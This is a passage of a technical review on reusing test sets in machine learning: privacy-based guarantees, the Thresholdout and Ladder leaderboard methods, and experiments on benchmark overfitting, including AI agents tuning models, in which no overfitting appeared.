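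The survey *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) attributes the usefulness of this definition to two properties. First, processing private answers cannot increase the privacy loss, so any classifier the developer builds from them is as private as the answers, provided the developer has no other access to the test set. Second, the losses of successive answers add up predictably, even when each classifier depends on earlier answers. For $k$ answers with loss $\rho$ each, the total is at most $k\rho$. Under the looser definition, it is roughly $\rho\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta)}$ when $\rho$ is small. For 1,000 answers at 0.01 each, the first total is 10 and the second is about 1.8, with $\delta$ at one in a million. This growth with $\sqrt k$ is why the test set must be of order $\sqrt k$ for noisy scores, compared with order $k$ for raw scores. Dwork and colleagues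 point out that older notions of algorithmic stability have neither property.

### The transfer theorem

Dwork and colleagues (2014) proved that if the answers are private and close to the test errors, they are also close to the population errors, a result called a transfer theorem. *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees* (Jung, Ligett and colleagues, 2019) gives a much simpler proof, which has two steps for the strict definition of privacy.

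Let $\pi$ be the full record of submitted classifiers and answers, and imagine an observer who knows the population and the record but has not seen the test set. By Bayes' rule, for the $i$-th test example $z_i$ and any possible value $z$,

$$\frac{\Pr[z_i = z \mid \pi]}{\Pr[z_i = z]} = \frac{\Pr[\pi \mid z_i = z]}{\Pr[\pi]}.$$

Differential privacy keeps the right-hand side between $e^{-\rho}$ and $e^{\rho}$, so each test example still looks to the observer almost like a fresh draw from the population. For any submitted classifier, the test error that the observer expects is within $e^{\rho}-1$ of the population error, which is about $\rho$ when $\rho$ is small.

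The other step connects this expectation to the answers. Suppose the answers are all within $\alpha$ of the test errors with probability $1-\beta$. Suppose also that, after the last answer, someone replaces the test set with a new one, drawn according to the probabilities that the observer assigns to the possible test sets. The record and the new test set have the same joint distribution as the record and the old one, so the answers are also within $\alpha$ of the new test errors with probability $1-\beta$. The procedure fixed its answers before the redraw, so they can be this reliable only if they are close to the average over all possible redraws, which is the error that the observer expects. By Markov's inequality, the probability that some answer misses this average by more than $\alpha + c$ is at most $\beta/c$, for any $c > 0$. Together, the two steps put every answer within $\alpha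 + c + (e^{\rho}-1)$ of the population error, except with probability at most $\beta/c$.

The proof is harder for the looser definition of privacy, which the $\sqrt k$ result needs. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) proves a version whose link between privacy and accuracy is optimal up to constants. It requires that the answers are within $\alpha$ of the test errors except with probability $\alpha\beta$, and that the procedure is private with $\rho=\alpha$ and $\delta=\alpha\beta$. The answers are then within a constant multiple of $\alpha$ of the population errors, except with probability of order $\beta$. The 2014 theorem required $\delta = (\beta/k)^{1/\alpha}$. For 1,000 answers, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both 0.05, that is about $10^{-86}$, while the new version allows 0.0025.

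The improvement reduced the required test set size from order $\sqrt k/\alpha^{2.5}$ to order $\sqrt k/\alpha^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. For an accuracy of one percentage point ($\alpha = 0.01$), this is a tenfold reduction. The theorem of Bassily and colleagues also covers any quantity that changes by at most $1/n$ when one example changes, such as the lowest error among several classifiers.

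### Thresholdout

Adding noise to every score treats all answers alike, although many only confirm what the developer already knew from the training data. Thresholdout, a procedure from the 2015 paper by Dwork and colleagues, counts only the others against a budget $B$. The organizer chooses $B$, a threshold $T$ and a noise level $\sigma$, and all the noise is Laplace noise.

1. Add noise of scale $2\sigma$ to $T$ to get a noisy threshold.
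2. When a classifier arrives, compute its average error on the training set and on the holdout set, and take the gap between them.
3. Compare the gap with the noisy threshold plus fresh noise of scale $4\sigma$.
4. If the gap is no larger, return the training error.
5. If the gap is larger, return the holdout error plus noise of scale $\sigma$. Subtract one from the budget and draw a new noisy threshold.
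6. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

With a threshold of four points, a classifier with a training error of 12.0% and a holdout error of 13.1% will usually pass. The developer sees 12.0% and learns only that the two errors are close. A classifier with a training error of 3.0% and a holdout error of 14.0% will almost certainly fail, in which case the developer sees a value near 14% and the budget falls by one.

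Any number of classifiers can pass without using up the budget. Replacing one holdout example changes every gap by at most $1/n$. If the noisy threshold were also $1/n$ higher, every classifier that passed before would still pass, so a single shift in the threshold noise is enough for all of them. Since that noise has scale $2\sigma$, the shift adds a privacy loss of $1/(2\sigma n)$. The classifier that finally exceeds the threshold needs a shift of up to $2/n$ in its own noise, which adds another $1/(2\sigma n)$, and releasing its noisy holdout error adds $1/(\sigma n)$. The loss is therefore $2/(\sigma n)$ for each classifier that exceeds the threshold, or $2B/(\sigma n)$ over the whole budget. Theorists call this the sparse vector technique.

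The guarantee concerns $m$ adaptively chosen classifiers and a tolerance $\tau$. With suitable settings, all answers are within $\tau$ of the population error with probability $1-\beta$, for as long as fewer than $B$ classifiers have had a training error more than $\tau/2$ away from their population error. The required size of the holdout set is of order

$$\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau^2}\cdot\min\Big\{B,\ \sqrt{B\,\ln\big(\ln(m/\beta)/\tau\big)}\Big\}.$$

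The first factor is the usual cost of $m$ classifiers fixed in advance, so the cost of adaptivity depends on the budget and hardly on $m$. But the constants are very large. These are the sizes that the proof requires for a tolerance of five percentage points at 95% confidence:

| Classifiers $m$ | Budget $B$ | Holdout examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 69 million |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 112 million |
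| 1,000 | 100 | 694 million |

The $\sqrt B$ form of the bound doesn't help here, because with these constants it gives the smaller number only when the budget exceeds about 25,000. In their synthetic test, Dwork and colleagues used 10,000 holdout examples and much less noise than the proof requires, and they state that the values in the proof are not meant for direct use.

Comparison with the training error causes another problem for today's large neural networks. A network with almost no training error and a population error of 15% has a gap of about 15 points, so every such submission will use up a unit of the budget. But the theorem does not require the first estimate to come from the training set. A developer could instead submit an error measured on a separate validation set, and the budget would then fall only when the validation set had become misleading.

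### SparseValidate

The same paper's SparseValidate procedure needs no noise. It lets the analyst ask any yes-or-no question about the holdout set, such as whether a classifier's holdout error differs from its training error by more than 3.75 points. It stops after $m$ questions or after $B$ answers of "yes", so there are at most $m^B$ possible series of answers. The description-length bound then limits how much the analyst can overfit the holdout set.

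When there are few failures, this simple argument requires far fewer examples than the noisy procedure. For 1,000 classifiers, ten failures, and the same five-point tolerance at 95% confidence, counting the possible series of answers gives a requirement of about 207,000 examples. This rises to about 300,000 if the procedure also returns the holdout error after each failure, rounded to the nearest five points. Thresholdout requires 69 million, more than 200 times either figure. Adding noise reduces the requirement only when the failure budget is so large that scaling with its square root outweighs this difference.

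SparseValidate also places no restriction on the questions an analyst can ask. An analyst may fit a model with many parameters to the holdout set and ask whether the parameters resemble those fitted to the training set, even if one example could change the parameters greatly. Differential privacy is less suited to such questions.

### The Ladder

Thresholdout is still designed to estimate the error of every classifier. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes a weaker requirement, which is to track only the error of the best classifier so far. The leaderboard error is the largest difference at any point between the published score and the lowest population error among the classifiers so far. The lower bounds for estimating the error of every adaptively chosen classifier do not apply to this easier task, for which Blum and Hardt designed a procedure called the Ladder.

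The Ladder has a step size $\eta$. If a new classifier's test error is more than $\eta$ below the last published score, the Ladder publishes the new test error, rounded to the nearest multiple of $\eta$. Otherwise it repeats the last published score. With a step of one percentage point, five submissions might go as follows:

| Submission | Test error (hidden) | Condition for a new score | Published score |
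|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.3% | none | 24% |
| 2 | 23.4% | below 23% | 24% |
| 3 | 22.1% | below 23% | 22% |
| 4 | 21.2% | below 21% | 22% |
| 5 | 20.6% | below 21% | 21% |

Submission 4's error rate is 0.9 points lower than submission 3's, but its developer gets the same reply as if the classifier were wrong on every example.

The proof bounds the number of possible classifiers by bounding the number of possible score records. Scores lie between 0 and 1 and each new one is lower by about $\eta$ or more, so there can be only about $1/\eta$ new scores. A list of which submissions earned a new score, and what each score was, determines the whole record and takes about $\log(kn)/\eta$ bits for $k$ submissions. The description-length bound then gives a margin of order $\sqrt{\log(kn)/(\eta n)}$, and the step adds an error of up to $\eta$. The two errors balance when $\eta$ is of order $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$,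 and the leaderboard error is then of the same order.

The number of submissions appears only inside the logarithm, whereas the majority-vote attack on exact scores can inflate accuracy by order $\sqrt{k/n}$. But the bound shrinks slowly with $n$, as $n^{-1/3}$. For 1,000 submissions at 95% confidence, the best choice of step guarantees a leaderboard error of at most about 16 percentage points with 10,000 test examples, and about 3.5 with a million. Blum and Hardt left open whether any procedure can close the gap to their lower bound of order $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$.

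They also proposed a version that sets its own step, because an organizer rarely knows in advance what step would suit a competition. It compares the losses of the new classifier and the previous best on each example, as in a paired test, and publishes a new score if the improvement exceeds one standard deviation of the average difference. In the earlier comparison of classifiers A and B, it would publish a new score for B's half-point improvement, which a fixed step of one point would have hidden. The rule corresponds to a significance level of about 0.15, but this is only a rough guide because the classifiers depend on the test set and the procedure does not correct for repeated testing.

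### The Shaky Ladder

In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) introduced the Shaky Ladder, which adds Laplace noise to each comparison with the previous best score and to each score it publishes. The noise reduces the leaderboard error from order $n^{-1/3}$ to order $n^{-0.4}$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

The exponent 2/5 also comes from balancing two errors. Let $\rho$ be the privacy loss for one new score. The noise then has scale about $1/(\rho n)$, and the step must be at least about as large, or noise alone could set a new record. A step of that size allows about $\rho n$ new scores. By the composition rule, their total privacy loss is about $\rho\sqrt{\rho n}$, which the transfer theorem converts into an error of the same order. Setting $\rho\sqrt{\rho n}$ equal to $1/(\rho n)$ gives $\rho = n^{-3/5}$, which makes both errors $n^{-2/5}$.

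| Rate, without constants and logarithms | 10,000 examples | 1,000,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ladder, $n^{-1/3}$ | 4.6 points | 1.0 point |
| Shaky Ladder, $n^{-2/5}$ | 2.5 points | 0.4 points |
| Lower bound, $n^{-1/2}$ | 1.0 point | 0.1 points |

Any rate better than $n^{-1/3}$ requires some noise. Hardt proved this for every procedure whose new scores stay within about $1/(2\sqrt n)$ of the actual test error, a class in which he includes the original Ladder. The ordinary majority vote does little harm to such procedures, because random classifiers soon stop setting records and the analyst stops receiving scores. It does more harm if the analyst knows the right labels for an easy part of the inputs. The first submission deliberately gets nearly all the easy inputs wrong and labels the rest at random. Each later submission corrects more of the easy inputs and draws new random labels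 for the rest, so that it sets a record and its published score shows how well its random labels did. About $n^{1/3}$ steps of size $n^{-1/3}$ are available, and a vote over that many random classifiers gains order $\sqrt{n^{1/3}/n}$, which is $n^{-1/3}$.

In Hardt's simulations of the majority vote, Gaussian noise with three times the standard deviation of a random classifier's score removed most of the gain. With 10,000 examples and 1,000 submissions, the vote would then score about 53% instead of 60%. This is less noise than the theorem requires, and Hardt conjectured that the best possible rate is $n^{-1/2}$. He also proved that any procedure with a better rate than the Shaky Ladder's would improve the best known bounds for estimating the error of every classifier, so proving the conjecture would be a major advance.

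### Several notions of best

All of these ladders assume one ranking. Language-model benchmarks often report several, for different tasks, safety criteria or costs, and users weight them differently. Allouah and Duchi ask what happens if a leaderboard must track the best model under any weighting a user might request. Their example has two criteria and three models, submitted in this order:

| Model | Error on criterion 1 | Error on criterion 2 | Equal weights |
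|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| 2 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 90% | 10% | 50% |

A leaderboard with equal weights would publish nothing new for model 3. A leaderboard that considers all weightings would publish a new score for each submission, because each is a clear improvement under at least one weighting. Model 2 is the best so far by ten points when the weights are equal, and model 3 is the best so far by thirty points when only criterion 2 counts.

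The frontier capacity is the length of the longest possible series of such improvements, each by at least a margin $\gamma$. With one criterion it is about $1/\gamma$, which is why the Ladder can publish only about $1/\eta$ new scores. If users may pick any one of $d$ criteria but not combine them, it is $1+d\lfloor 1/\gamma\rfloor$, or 1,001 for ten criteria and a margin of one percentage point. If they may combine criteria with any weights, it can grow exponentially with $d$, even for a constant margin.

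When the number of criteria $d$ is of order $\log k$, an exponential in $d$ reaches $k$, and an analyst can arrange $k$ models so that each is the best so far by a clear margin under some weighting. The analyst can then add to each model's errors a small amount that depends on an arbitrary statistical query. These changes are smaller than the margin, so the model remains the best and the leaderboard has to report its score, which contains the answer to the query. The analyst therefore gets answers to $k$ adaptive queries, which requires a test set of order $\sqrt k$, as if the leaderboard had to estimate every model's error. For any fixed number of criteria, a test set of order $\log k$ is still enough. The $\sqrt k$ requirement remains even if the leaderboard names only an approximately best model and publishes no scores. The analyst can submit one model whose error contains the unknown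 answer and another with a chosen error, see which one wins, and repeat with new pairs to find the answer by binary search.

Allouah and Duchi also give a procedure, the Frontier Ladder, with a matching upper bound up to logarithmic factors and constants. It must check more than whether a new model improves the error under the weighting that the current user requested. Suppose model 1 has errors of 0% on criterion 1 and 100% on criterion 2, and model 2 has the reverse. If the user asks only about criterion 1 when model 2 arrives, model 2 is no improvement, but discarding it would give a wrong answer to the next user, who asks about criterion 2.

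The Frontier Ladder therefore keeps a list of noisy error profiles, with one number per criterion. For each new model, it calculates the largest improvement over the list under any allowed weighting and uses the sparse vector technique to compare this improvement with a threshold. If the improvement is large enough, it adds Gaussian noise to the model's profile and puts the noisy profile on the list. It reports the best score on the list under the requested weighting. If a model with errors of 30% and 60% were submitted after the three models in the table, it would not join the list. It beats model 1 on criterion 2 and model 2 on criterion 1, but no weighting makes it better than both.

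The required test set grows with the square root of the frontier capacity. When that exceeds $\sqrt k$, the organizer does better to ignore the list and add noise directly to the best score. Allouah and Duchi show, by attacking real language-model benchmarks, that multi-criteria feedback can be exploited, but they do not establish how often this happens in ordinary development.

### Costs and adoption

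For realistic test sets, the guarantees of the noisy methods are usually too weak to use. If an organizer adds Gaussian noise to the scores of 1,000 adaptively chosen classifiers and wants all of them to be accurate to within five points at 95% confidence, the constants that Allouah and Duchi take from Bassily and colleagues require about 150 million examples. A fresh test set for every classifier would require only 2.1 million in total. The later analysis by Jung and colleagues lowers the requirement for noisy reuse to about 1.5 million. Under that analysis, reuse starts to need fewer examples than fresh test sets at around 500 classifiers, when both need about a million. On a test set of 10,000, the same analysis guarantees 100 noisy answers only to within about 30 points, while counting bits guarantees 100 exact scores to within 21.5 points.

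The Frontier Ladder's published settings also require a very large test set. For accuracy within ten percentage points at 95% confidence, with a single criterion and at least 401 submissions, they add noise with a standard deviation of at least $170{,}000/n$, where $n$ is the number of test examples. Keeping this standard deviation below one percentage point takes more than 17 million examples.

Even if the test set is large enough, a budget causes practical problems. Thresholdout stops answering when the budget runs out, and on a public benchmark one careless participant could use it up for everyone. The organizer would then have to turn away later participants or collect a fresh holdout set. The Ladder never stops answering, but it publishes only the best score, so ranking all participants requires more than one Ladder. The organizer can run one per team, but a team could then open several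 accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that with $M$ accounts the error stays within $t$ if the test set is of order $M/t^3$, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 200 accounts and an error of five percentage points, $M/t^3$ is 1.6 million examples. Blum and Hardt suggest running one Ladder for each rank instead, so that the method does not depend on who owns which account.

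Researchers would also lose the exact scores they publish in tables. They often remove one component of a model to measure its contribution. The reduced model usually does worse than the full one, so the Ladder would give them no score for it. A noisy score could show the drop in performance only if the drop were larger than the noise. Paired comparisons need the result on every example, which none of these procedures releases.

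Blum and Hardt tested how much their parameter-free version of the Ladder would change the rankings in a real competition. They replayed 1,785 submissions from 200 teams to a Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality. In the top ten, two entries swapped places on the private leaderboard and three changed places on the public one, and the differences were not statistically significant. The contest had shown little overfitting, so the replay did not measure how well the Ladder prevents it.

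There is little evidence that these methods have been adopted. Blum and Hardt hoped in 2015 that someone would use the Ladder in a live competition. Jung and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the literature on private reuse had so far made little difference in practice, largely because of the size of the constants. The Ladder's code has been public since May 2015, and its entry in the Julia Packages catalogue, *A reliable leaderboard algorithm for machine learning competitions* (2015), lists 16 stars from users who like it. Allouah and Duchi still list as an open question whether a simpler and faster mechanism than the Frontier Ladder could preserve useful comparisons on test sets of realistic size.

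## Controlled experiments on tuning with test data

The guarantees in the previous section hold for every possible developer, which is why they are so loose. To learn how far a particular kind of tuning distorts a test error, researchers can do the tuning themselves. They decide how much of the test set the tuner sees, run the tuning, and score the resulting classifier on a second sample that the tuning did not use. Both samples come from one random split, so distribution shift cannot explain a drop in accuracy from the first to the second. If the researchers also run the same tuning without access to the test set, the difference between the two runs is the effect of that access.

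In a controlled experiment, researchers can test whether tuning on test data causes a gap between test error and true error and measure its size, but they can't learn how common such gaps are in practice, because they also choose how the tuner behaves. An analyst programmed to exploit the test set will do so whether or not real developers do. The experiments below differ mostly in how much of the tuner's behavior the researchers specify. The first runs a programmed analyst on pure noise, and the last lets AI agents search for better models in any way they like.

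### Selecting features from pure noise

Dwork and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst whose data contain nothing to learn. The training and holdout sets have 10,000 examples each, and each example has 10,000 features drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The labels are fair coin flips, so every classifier has a true accuracy of 50%.

The analyst follows a common recipe, first computing each feature's correlation with the label on both the training set and the holdout set. The analyst keeps a feature only if the two correlations have the same sign and are both at least 0.01 in size, which is one standard deviation of a correlation produced by chance alone. Of the remaining features, the analyst takes the $k$ with the strongest training correlations and lets them vote with equal weights, each in the direction of its correlation. The analyst then measures the accuracy of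 this vote on the same holdout set.

With $k = 500$, holdout accuracy averaged over 63% in 100 repetitions, about 13 points above chance. About 32% of noise features pass the 0.01 mark on any one set, so about 5% of them, or 500, pass it on both sets with the same sign. Their average holdout correlation is 0.0153, because the analyst has thrown out the weaker ones. On a holdout example, the sum of the 500 votes leans toward the right label by $500 \times 0.0153 = 7.6$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{500} = 22.4$, so the expected accuracy is $\Phi(7.6/22.4)$, or 63%. The majority vote over random classifiers works the same way, but its average advantage was only 0.80 standard deviations per classifier, compared with 1.53 here, where the filter selects stronger features.

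The training accuracy was also over 63%, so an analyst who checked for overfitting by comparing training and holdout accuracy would find nothing wrong. Dwork and colleagues point out that cross-validation would not help either if the analyst used it only to check the correlations, because the analyst would still be using the same data to select the features and score the final classifier.

The researchers then repeated the experiment, this time giving the analyst access to the holdout set only through Thresholdout, with a threshold of 0.04. For a noise feature, the training and holdout correlations typically differ by only about 0.014, so the analyst usually got back the training value and learned nothing new. The selected classifier did essentially no better on the holdout set than on fresh data. The accuracy Thresholdout reported could still be off by up to four percentage points, the size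 of the threshold.

In a second run, 20 of the 10,000 features carried information about the label. Their mean was 0.06 for one label and −0.06 for the other. One of these features alone predicts the label with 52.4% accuracy, and a vote of all 20 reaches 60.6%. The analyst still found a good classifier with Thresholdout, so the protection did not hide the real signal.

This second data set shows that reusing the holdout set can lead an analyst to choose a worse classifier, as well as inflate its score. By the calculation above, a vote of the 20 informative features scores about 61% on the holdout set, and a vote of 500 features, 480 of them noise, scores about 65%. An analyst who chooses $k$ by holdout accuracy would use 500 features. The true accuracy of that vote is 52%, because the noise features dilute the informative ones.

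No step of the recipe looks like cheating, but the experiment's conditions make it unusually easy to overfit the holdout set. The analyst sees 10,000 holdout correlations, far more information than a developer gets from a few dozen test scores, and nearly all of them involve features with no predictive value.

### Random routers on language-model benchmarks

Allouah and Duchi applied the same idea to real benchmarks, using four public snapshots of language-model results: HELM Capabilities, HELM Lite, LiveBench and the Open LLM Leaderboard. Each covers between five and ten tasks and includes every model's result on every question. Scoring a router, a program that sends each question to one of several models, therefore takes little compute, because its result on any question can be looked up without running a model.

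For each benchmark, the researchers set aside some questions and used them to pick two strong models with different weaknesses. They created thousands of routers, each of which assigned every possible question to one of the two models by a coin flip made in advance. Apart from luck, all these routers perform equally well, about halfway between the two models. The researchers randomly divided the remaining questions into a reused part, which produced the feedback, and a held-out part. They submitted the real models from the leaderboard first, then the routers, and repeated the procedure with 250 different divisions.

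Under score-only feedback, the attacker saw a router's average score only if it beat every earlier average. Under per-task feedback, the attacker saw a router's score on each task unless some earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on at least one. Like the Ladder, both rules withhold many of the scores. At the end, the attacker combined the routers that had done well into one final router, which sent each question to the model that most of them chose.

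A "false winner" is a final router that ranks first among the real models on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones. The score gap for a trial is the largest difference, at any point in the trial, between the published best average and the best average on the held-out questions. The table shows the 90th percentile of this gap over the 250 trials, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Reused questions | Score gap, score-only | Score gap, per-task | False winners, score-only | False winners, per-task |
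|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 1,064 | 3.9 | 6.4 | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveBench | 204 | 7.2 | 10.5 | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| HELM Lite | 2,721 | 2.0 | 4.6 | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Open LLM | 1,278 | 3.5 | 11.9 | 61.2% | 100% |
| Average | | 4.1 | 8.4 | 48.5% | 95.2% |

No final router ranked first on the held-out questions in any trial. On HELM Capabilities, which has 68 real models, the final router built from per-task feedback had an average rank of 1.3 on the reused questions and 5.7 on the held-out ones.

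The size of a gap is weak evidence of tuning by itself, because the reused and held-out scores both have sampling error. LiveBench has only 204 reused questions, so an average score on them can easily be off by several points without any tuning. Comparing the two kinds of feedback is more informative, because the attacker submitted the same routers in the same order on the same questions. Per-task feedback added 2.5 points to the gap on HELM Capabilities, 2.6 on HELM Lite, 3.3 on LiveBench and 8.5 on Open LLM.

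The HELM Lite results show most clearly why per-task feedback is much easier to exploit than score-only feedback. The attacker submitted more than 32,000 random routers. Under score-only feedback, hardly any of them set a record, because the halfway point between the two models' scores was too far below the best real model's score. The attacker learned nothing and produced a false winner in 0.8% of trials. Under per-task feedback, about 13,000 routers qualified for release, because with ten tasks an earlier submission is rarely at least as good on all of them. Combining the better ones produced a false winner in 99.2% of trials.

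The 48.5% average for score-only feedback probably comes more from luck, in taking the best of many routers, than from adaptation. On the other three benchmarks, the attacker saw only about two router scores per trial, so it had very little to combine. But each of those scores was a record among thousands of random routers, and the two models behind the routers were already near the top of the ranking.

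Allouah and Duchi also required each new record to beat the earlier ones by a margin. On HELM Capabilities, a margin of half a percentage point reduced false winners to 8.4% of trials under score-only feedback and 66.8% under per-task feedback. Larger margins reduced them further but also withheld real improvements, so the published best score became less accurate.

The experiment uses real questions, models and scores, but its attacker does not resemble a real developer. Developers don't improve language models by submitting 32,000 coin-flip routers, and the researchers chose these two models because mixing them could raise the score. The use of per-task scores is more realistic, since many leaderboards publish them, often with fewer restrictions than in this experiment.

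### Thirty settings, chosen on validation or test data

Fregonara and colleagues studied something that developers demonstrably do, which is to try a few dozen hyperparameter settings and keep the one with the best test score. They used two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and the small synthetic MNIST-1D, and three language tasks from the GLUE collection: RTE (does one sentence follow from another?), MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) and CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?). For each benchmark they took eight network architectures and did the following 30 times per architecture:

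1. Divide the data at random into a training set and equally large validation and test sets.
2. Draw 30 hyperparameter settings at random, including the random seed, and train a model with each.
3. Record every model's validation accuracy and test accuracy.
4. Pick the model with the best validation accuracy and the model with the best test accuracy, and compare the two on the test set.

This adds up to 36,000 models. Both rules choose from the same 30 models, so the difference in step 4 depends only on the data used to choose. The validation and test sets are random samples of equal size, so the two rules pick equally good models on average, and the whole difference is inflation.

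| Benchmark | Test examples | Inflation, range over architectures | Inflation, average | Standard deviation of one test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.1 to 0.2 points | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.2 to 0.9 points | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 0.7 to 1.6 points | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| MRPC | 750 | 1.0 to 1.6 points | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| RTE | 509 | 1.3 to 2.8 points | 1.8 | 2.1 |

The last column gives the standard deviation of a single test score due to chance, calculated from the number of test examples and the average accuracy. It explains most of the variation in inflation between benchmarks. Average inflation is between half a standard deviation and one standard deviation on every benchmark, so it is small on CIFAR-10 mainly because the test set is large. If the 30 models had been equally good and had made independent mistakes, the best test score would have been about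 two standard deviations too high. The actual inflation was much smaller because models with the same architecture fail on many of the same examples and because some settings are better than others. On CIFAR-10, the two rules gave the same test accuracy in 48% of runs, nearly always because they had picked the same model.

A further check used CIFAR-10.1, a separate set of 2,000 images that other researchers had collected to match CIFAR-10. On average, the models chosen on validation data scored 86.16% and those chosen on test data 86.12%, so the test-tuned models had lost their advantage. Choosing directly by the CIFAR-10.1 score gave 86.55%. This gain of 0.4 points is larger than the 0.1-point gain on CIFAR-10, as expected with a test set about a fifth the size.

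Fregonara and colleagues also tested whether tuning on the test set changes which architecture looks best. They ranked the eight architectures on each of the five benchmarks by average score over the 30 runs. When one architecture was tuned on the test set and the other seven on validation data, it moved up in the ranking in 18 of the 40 combinations of architecture and benchmark. When all eight were tuned on the test set, an architecture moved up in only 2 of the 40. Both times it overtook a neighbour that was less than a third of a point ahead, a gap much smaller than the variation between runs. The best architecture stayed the same on all five benchmarks.

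This happens because tuning every model on the test set raises every score by roughly the same amount. The researchers conclude that it is reasonable to compare test-tuned models with each other, but unfair to compare them with validation-tuned ones. However, the experiment tried exactly 30 settings for every architecture. A developer who tries 300 settings for a new method and copies the old method's settings from an earlier paper is making something much closer to the unfair comparison, even if the test set guided both choices.

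Inflation was smaller than the run-to-run standard deviation in 35 of the 40 cases. This is only partly reassuring, because repeating the experiment averages out run-to-run variation, which goes in both directions, but not inflation, which is always upward.

The experiment's main limit, which Fregonara and colleagues stress, is that it uses random search. It fixes all 30 settings before computing any test score, so it measures the bias from picking the best of a fixed list, not the effect of adaptive reuse. They expect that methods that learn from earlier results, including manual tuning, could produce larger gaps. They also tried 100 settings with 10,000 test examples for one network, and the inflation was still small compared with the variation between runs.

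### When a search ends with a worse model

Inflation matters most to someone who reads the score, but a developer who uses the model may care more about whether the search returned a good one. Suppose a search first finds a setting with a validation error of 20% and a true error of 21%, then moves to one with 17% and 18%, and finally to one with 16% and 19%. The validation error fell at every step, but the final model's true error is one point higher than the previous model's.

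Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, call this one-point difference overtuning. To compare different problems, they divide it by the difference in true error between the first setting and the best one the search selected at any point. Here that is 21 − 18 = 3 points, so the relative overtuning is one third. A value above 1 means that the search ended with a worse model than it started with. If the last setting in the example had a true error of 22%, the relative overtuning would be four thirds.

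This differs from the gap between validation and test error. If every validation error were five points too low, the gap would be large, but the settings would stay in the same order and the search would still choose the right one.

Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven published collections of search records, all from random search or fixed grids of settings, in which the original researchers had stored both a validation score and a separate test score for each setting. They excluded the roughly 38.5% of searches in which tuning improved the test score by less than 0.1 percentage points or not at all, because the ratio is undefined or unstable when its denominator is zero or close to it. Of the remaining searches, about 60% showed no overtuning, 70% lost less than a tenth of the possible improvement, and 10% ended with a worse model than the first one tried.

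Overtuning varied widely across the collections. FCNet showed almost none, while in TabRepo and a collection from a study of reshuffled data splits, overtuning affected more than half of the searches, and more than 15% ended worse than they began.

The 10% may be too low, because the excluded searches include those in which the first setting was best and any later change could only do harm. It may instead be too high. A search that could have gained 0.2 points but lost 0.3 counts as severe, although few users would notice the difference. The separate test sets are also finite, so an earlier setting will sometimes look better than the final one by luck, which adds to the measured overtuning.

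These records come from searches that people ran for other purposes, without trying to provoke overfitting, so they are better evidence about ordinary tuning than a designed attack is. Like the experiment by Fregonara and colleagues, they mostly involve no adaptivity. For adaptive searches, Schneider and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Schröder and co-authors that compared random search with Bayesian optimization, which uses the results so far to choose the next setting. On 64 datasets, Bayesian optimization had a larger gap between validation and test error, and part of the gap grew with the number of steps, but it also found slightly better models. An older study of 17 datasets, by Fabris and Freitas, found no link between the gap and the number of steps.

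Newer evidence suggests that the effects are small. *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026), a paper on faster search methods, plots each method's distance from the best known result over 200 steps, on both validation and test data. The validation results were consistently slightly better, but the two curves fell together, and the gap would not have changed the paper's main conclusions.

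### AI agents as the developers

In the experiments so far, a fixed rule did the tuning. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* describes a study in which Bertran, Roth and Wu gave this job to AI agents that could read results, form ideas and rewrite their own training code. Each agent, an instance of Anthropic's Claude Opus, received a training set, a simple starting program and an instruction to try a range of approaches and use the score to choose among them. It could submit a trained model at any time and receive its score on a validation set it never saw. The validation set thus served as a reused test set, while the researchers kept a holdout set of the same size for themselves.

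The eight tasks included predicting income from census records, classifying images and training a small language model. An agent could go through several hundred rounds of changes. On all eight tasks, the validation and holdout scores stayed close throughout and no overfitting appeared, although the agents had enough feedback to overfit. With feedback on 300 random classifiers, a majority vote can score nearly eight points above chance on a test set of 5,000 examples with coin-flip labels.

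The researchers then tested how much of each agent's success depended on the validation set. Whenever an agent reached a new best score, a second agent read the full record of its work and summarized the method in at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or pieces of words). A third agent then tried to build the same model from the summary and the training data, without seeing any validation scores. One summary, for a task that asks whether a film review is positive, names a public pretrained model and gives the step size, the batch size and a few other settings.

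In 38 of 41 cases, the third agent's model came within 5% of the original validation score, with either length of summary. Two of the failures were on ImageNet and one was on CIFAR-10. Agents that received a blank summary did about as well as the first agent's first attempt and never came close to its later results, so the summaries contained the useful information.

The 5% allowance is generous, though, because it is relative to the score: a model with 94% accuracy counts as reproduced if the reproduction scores above about 89%. On the film-review task, where the best models reached about 94%, even an agent given a blank summary scored 91%. A reproduction within 5% therefore rules out heavy overfitting but not a bias of two or three points. The close match between validation and holdout scores is stronger evidence against a bias that small.

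### A Ladder with one-bit replies

Bertran, Roth and Wu repeated all eight tasks, but instead of a score, the agent received one bit indicating whether its model beat the best one so far. This simplifies the Ladder by publishing no scores and counting any improvement, however small. On all eight tasks, the agents did as well on the holdout set as they had with exact scores, or slightly better. The exact scores had apparently been of little use, perhaps because most of the agents' ideas differed enough in performance for one bit to separate the good from the bad.

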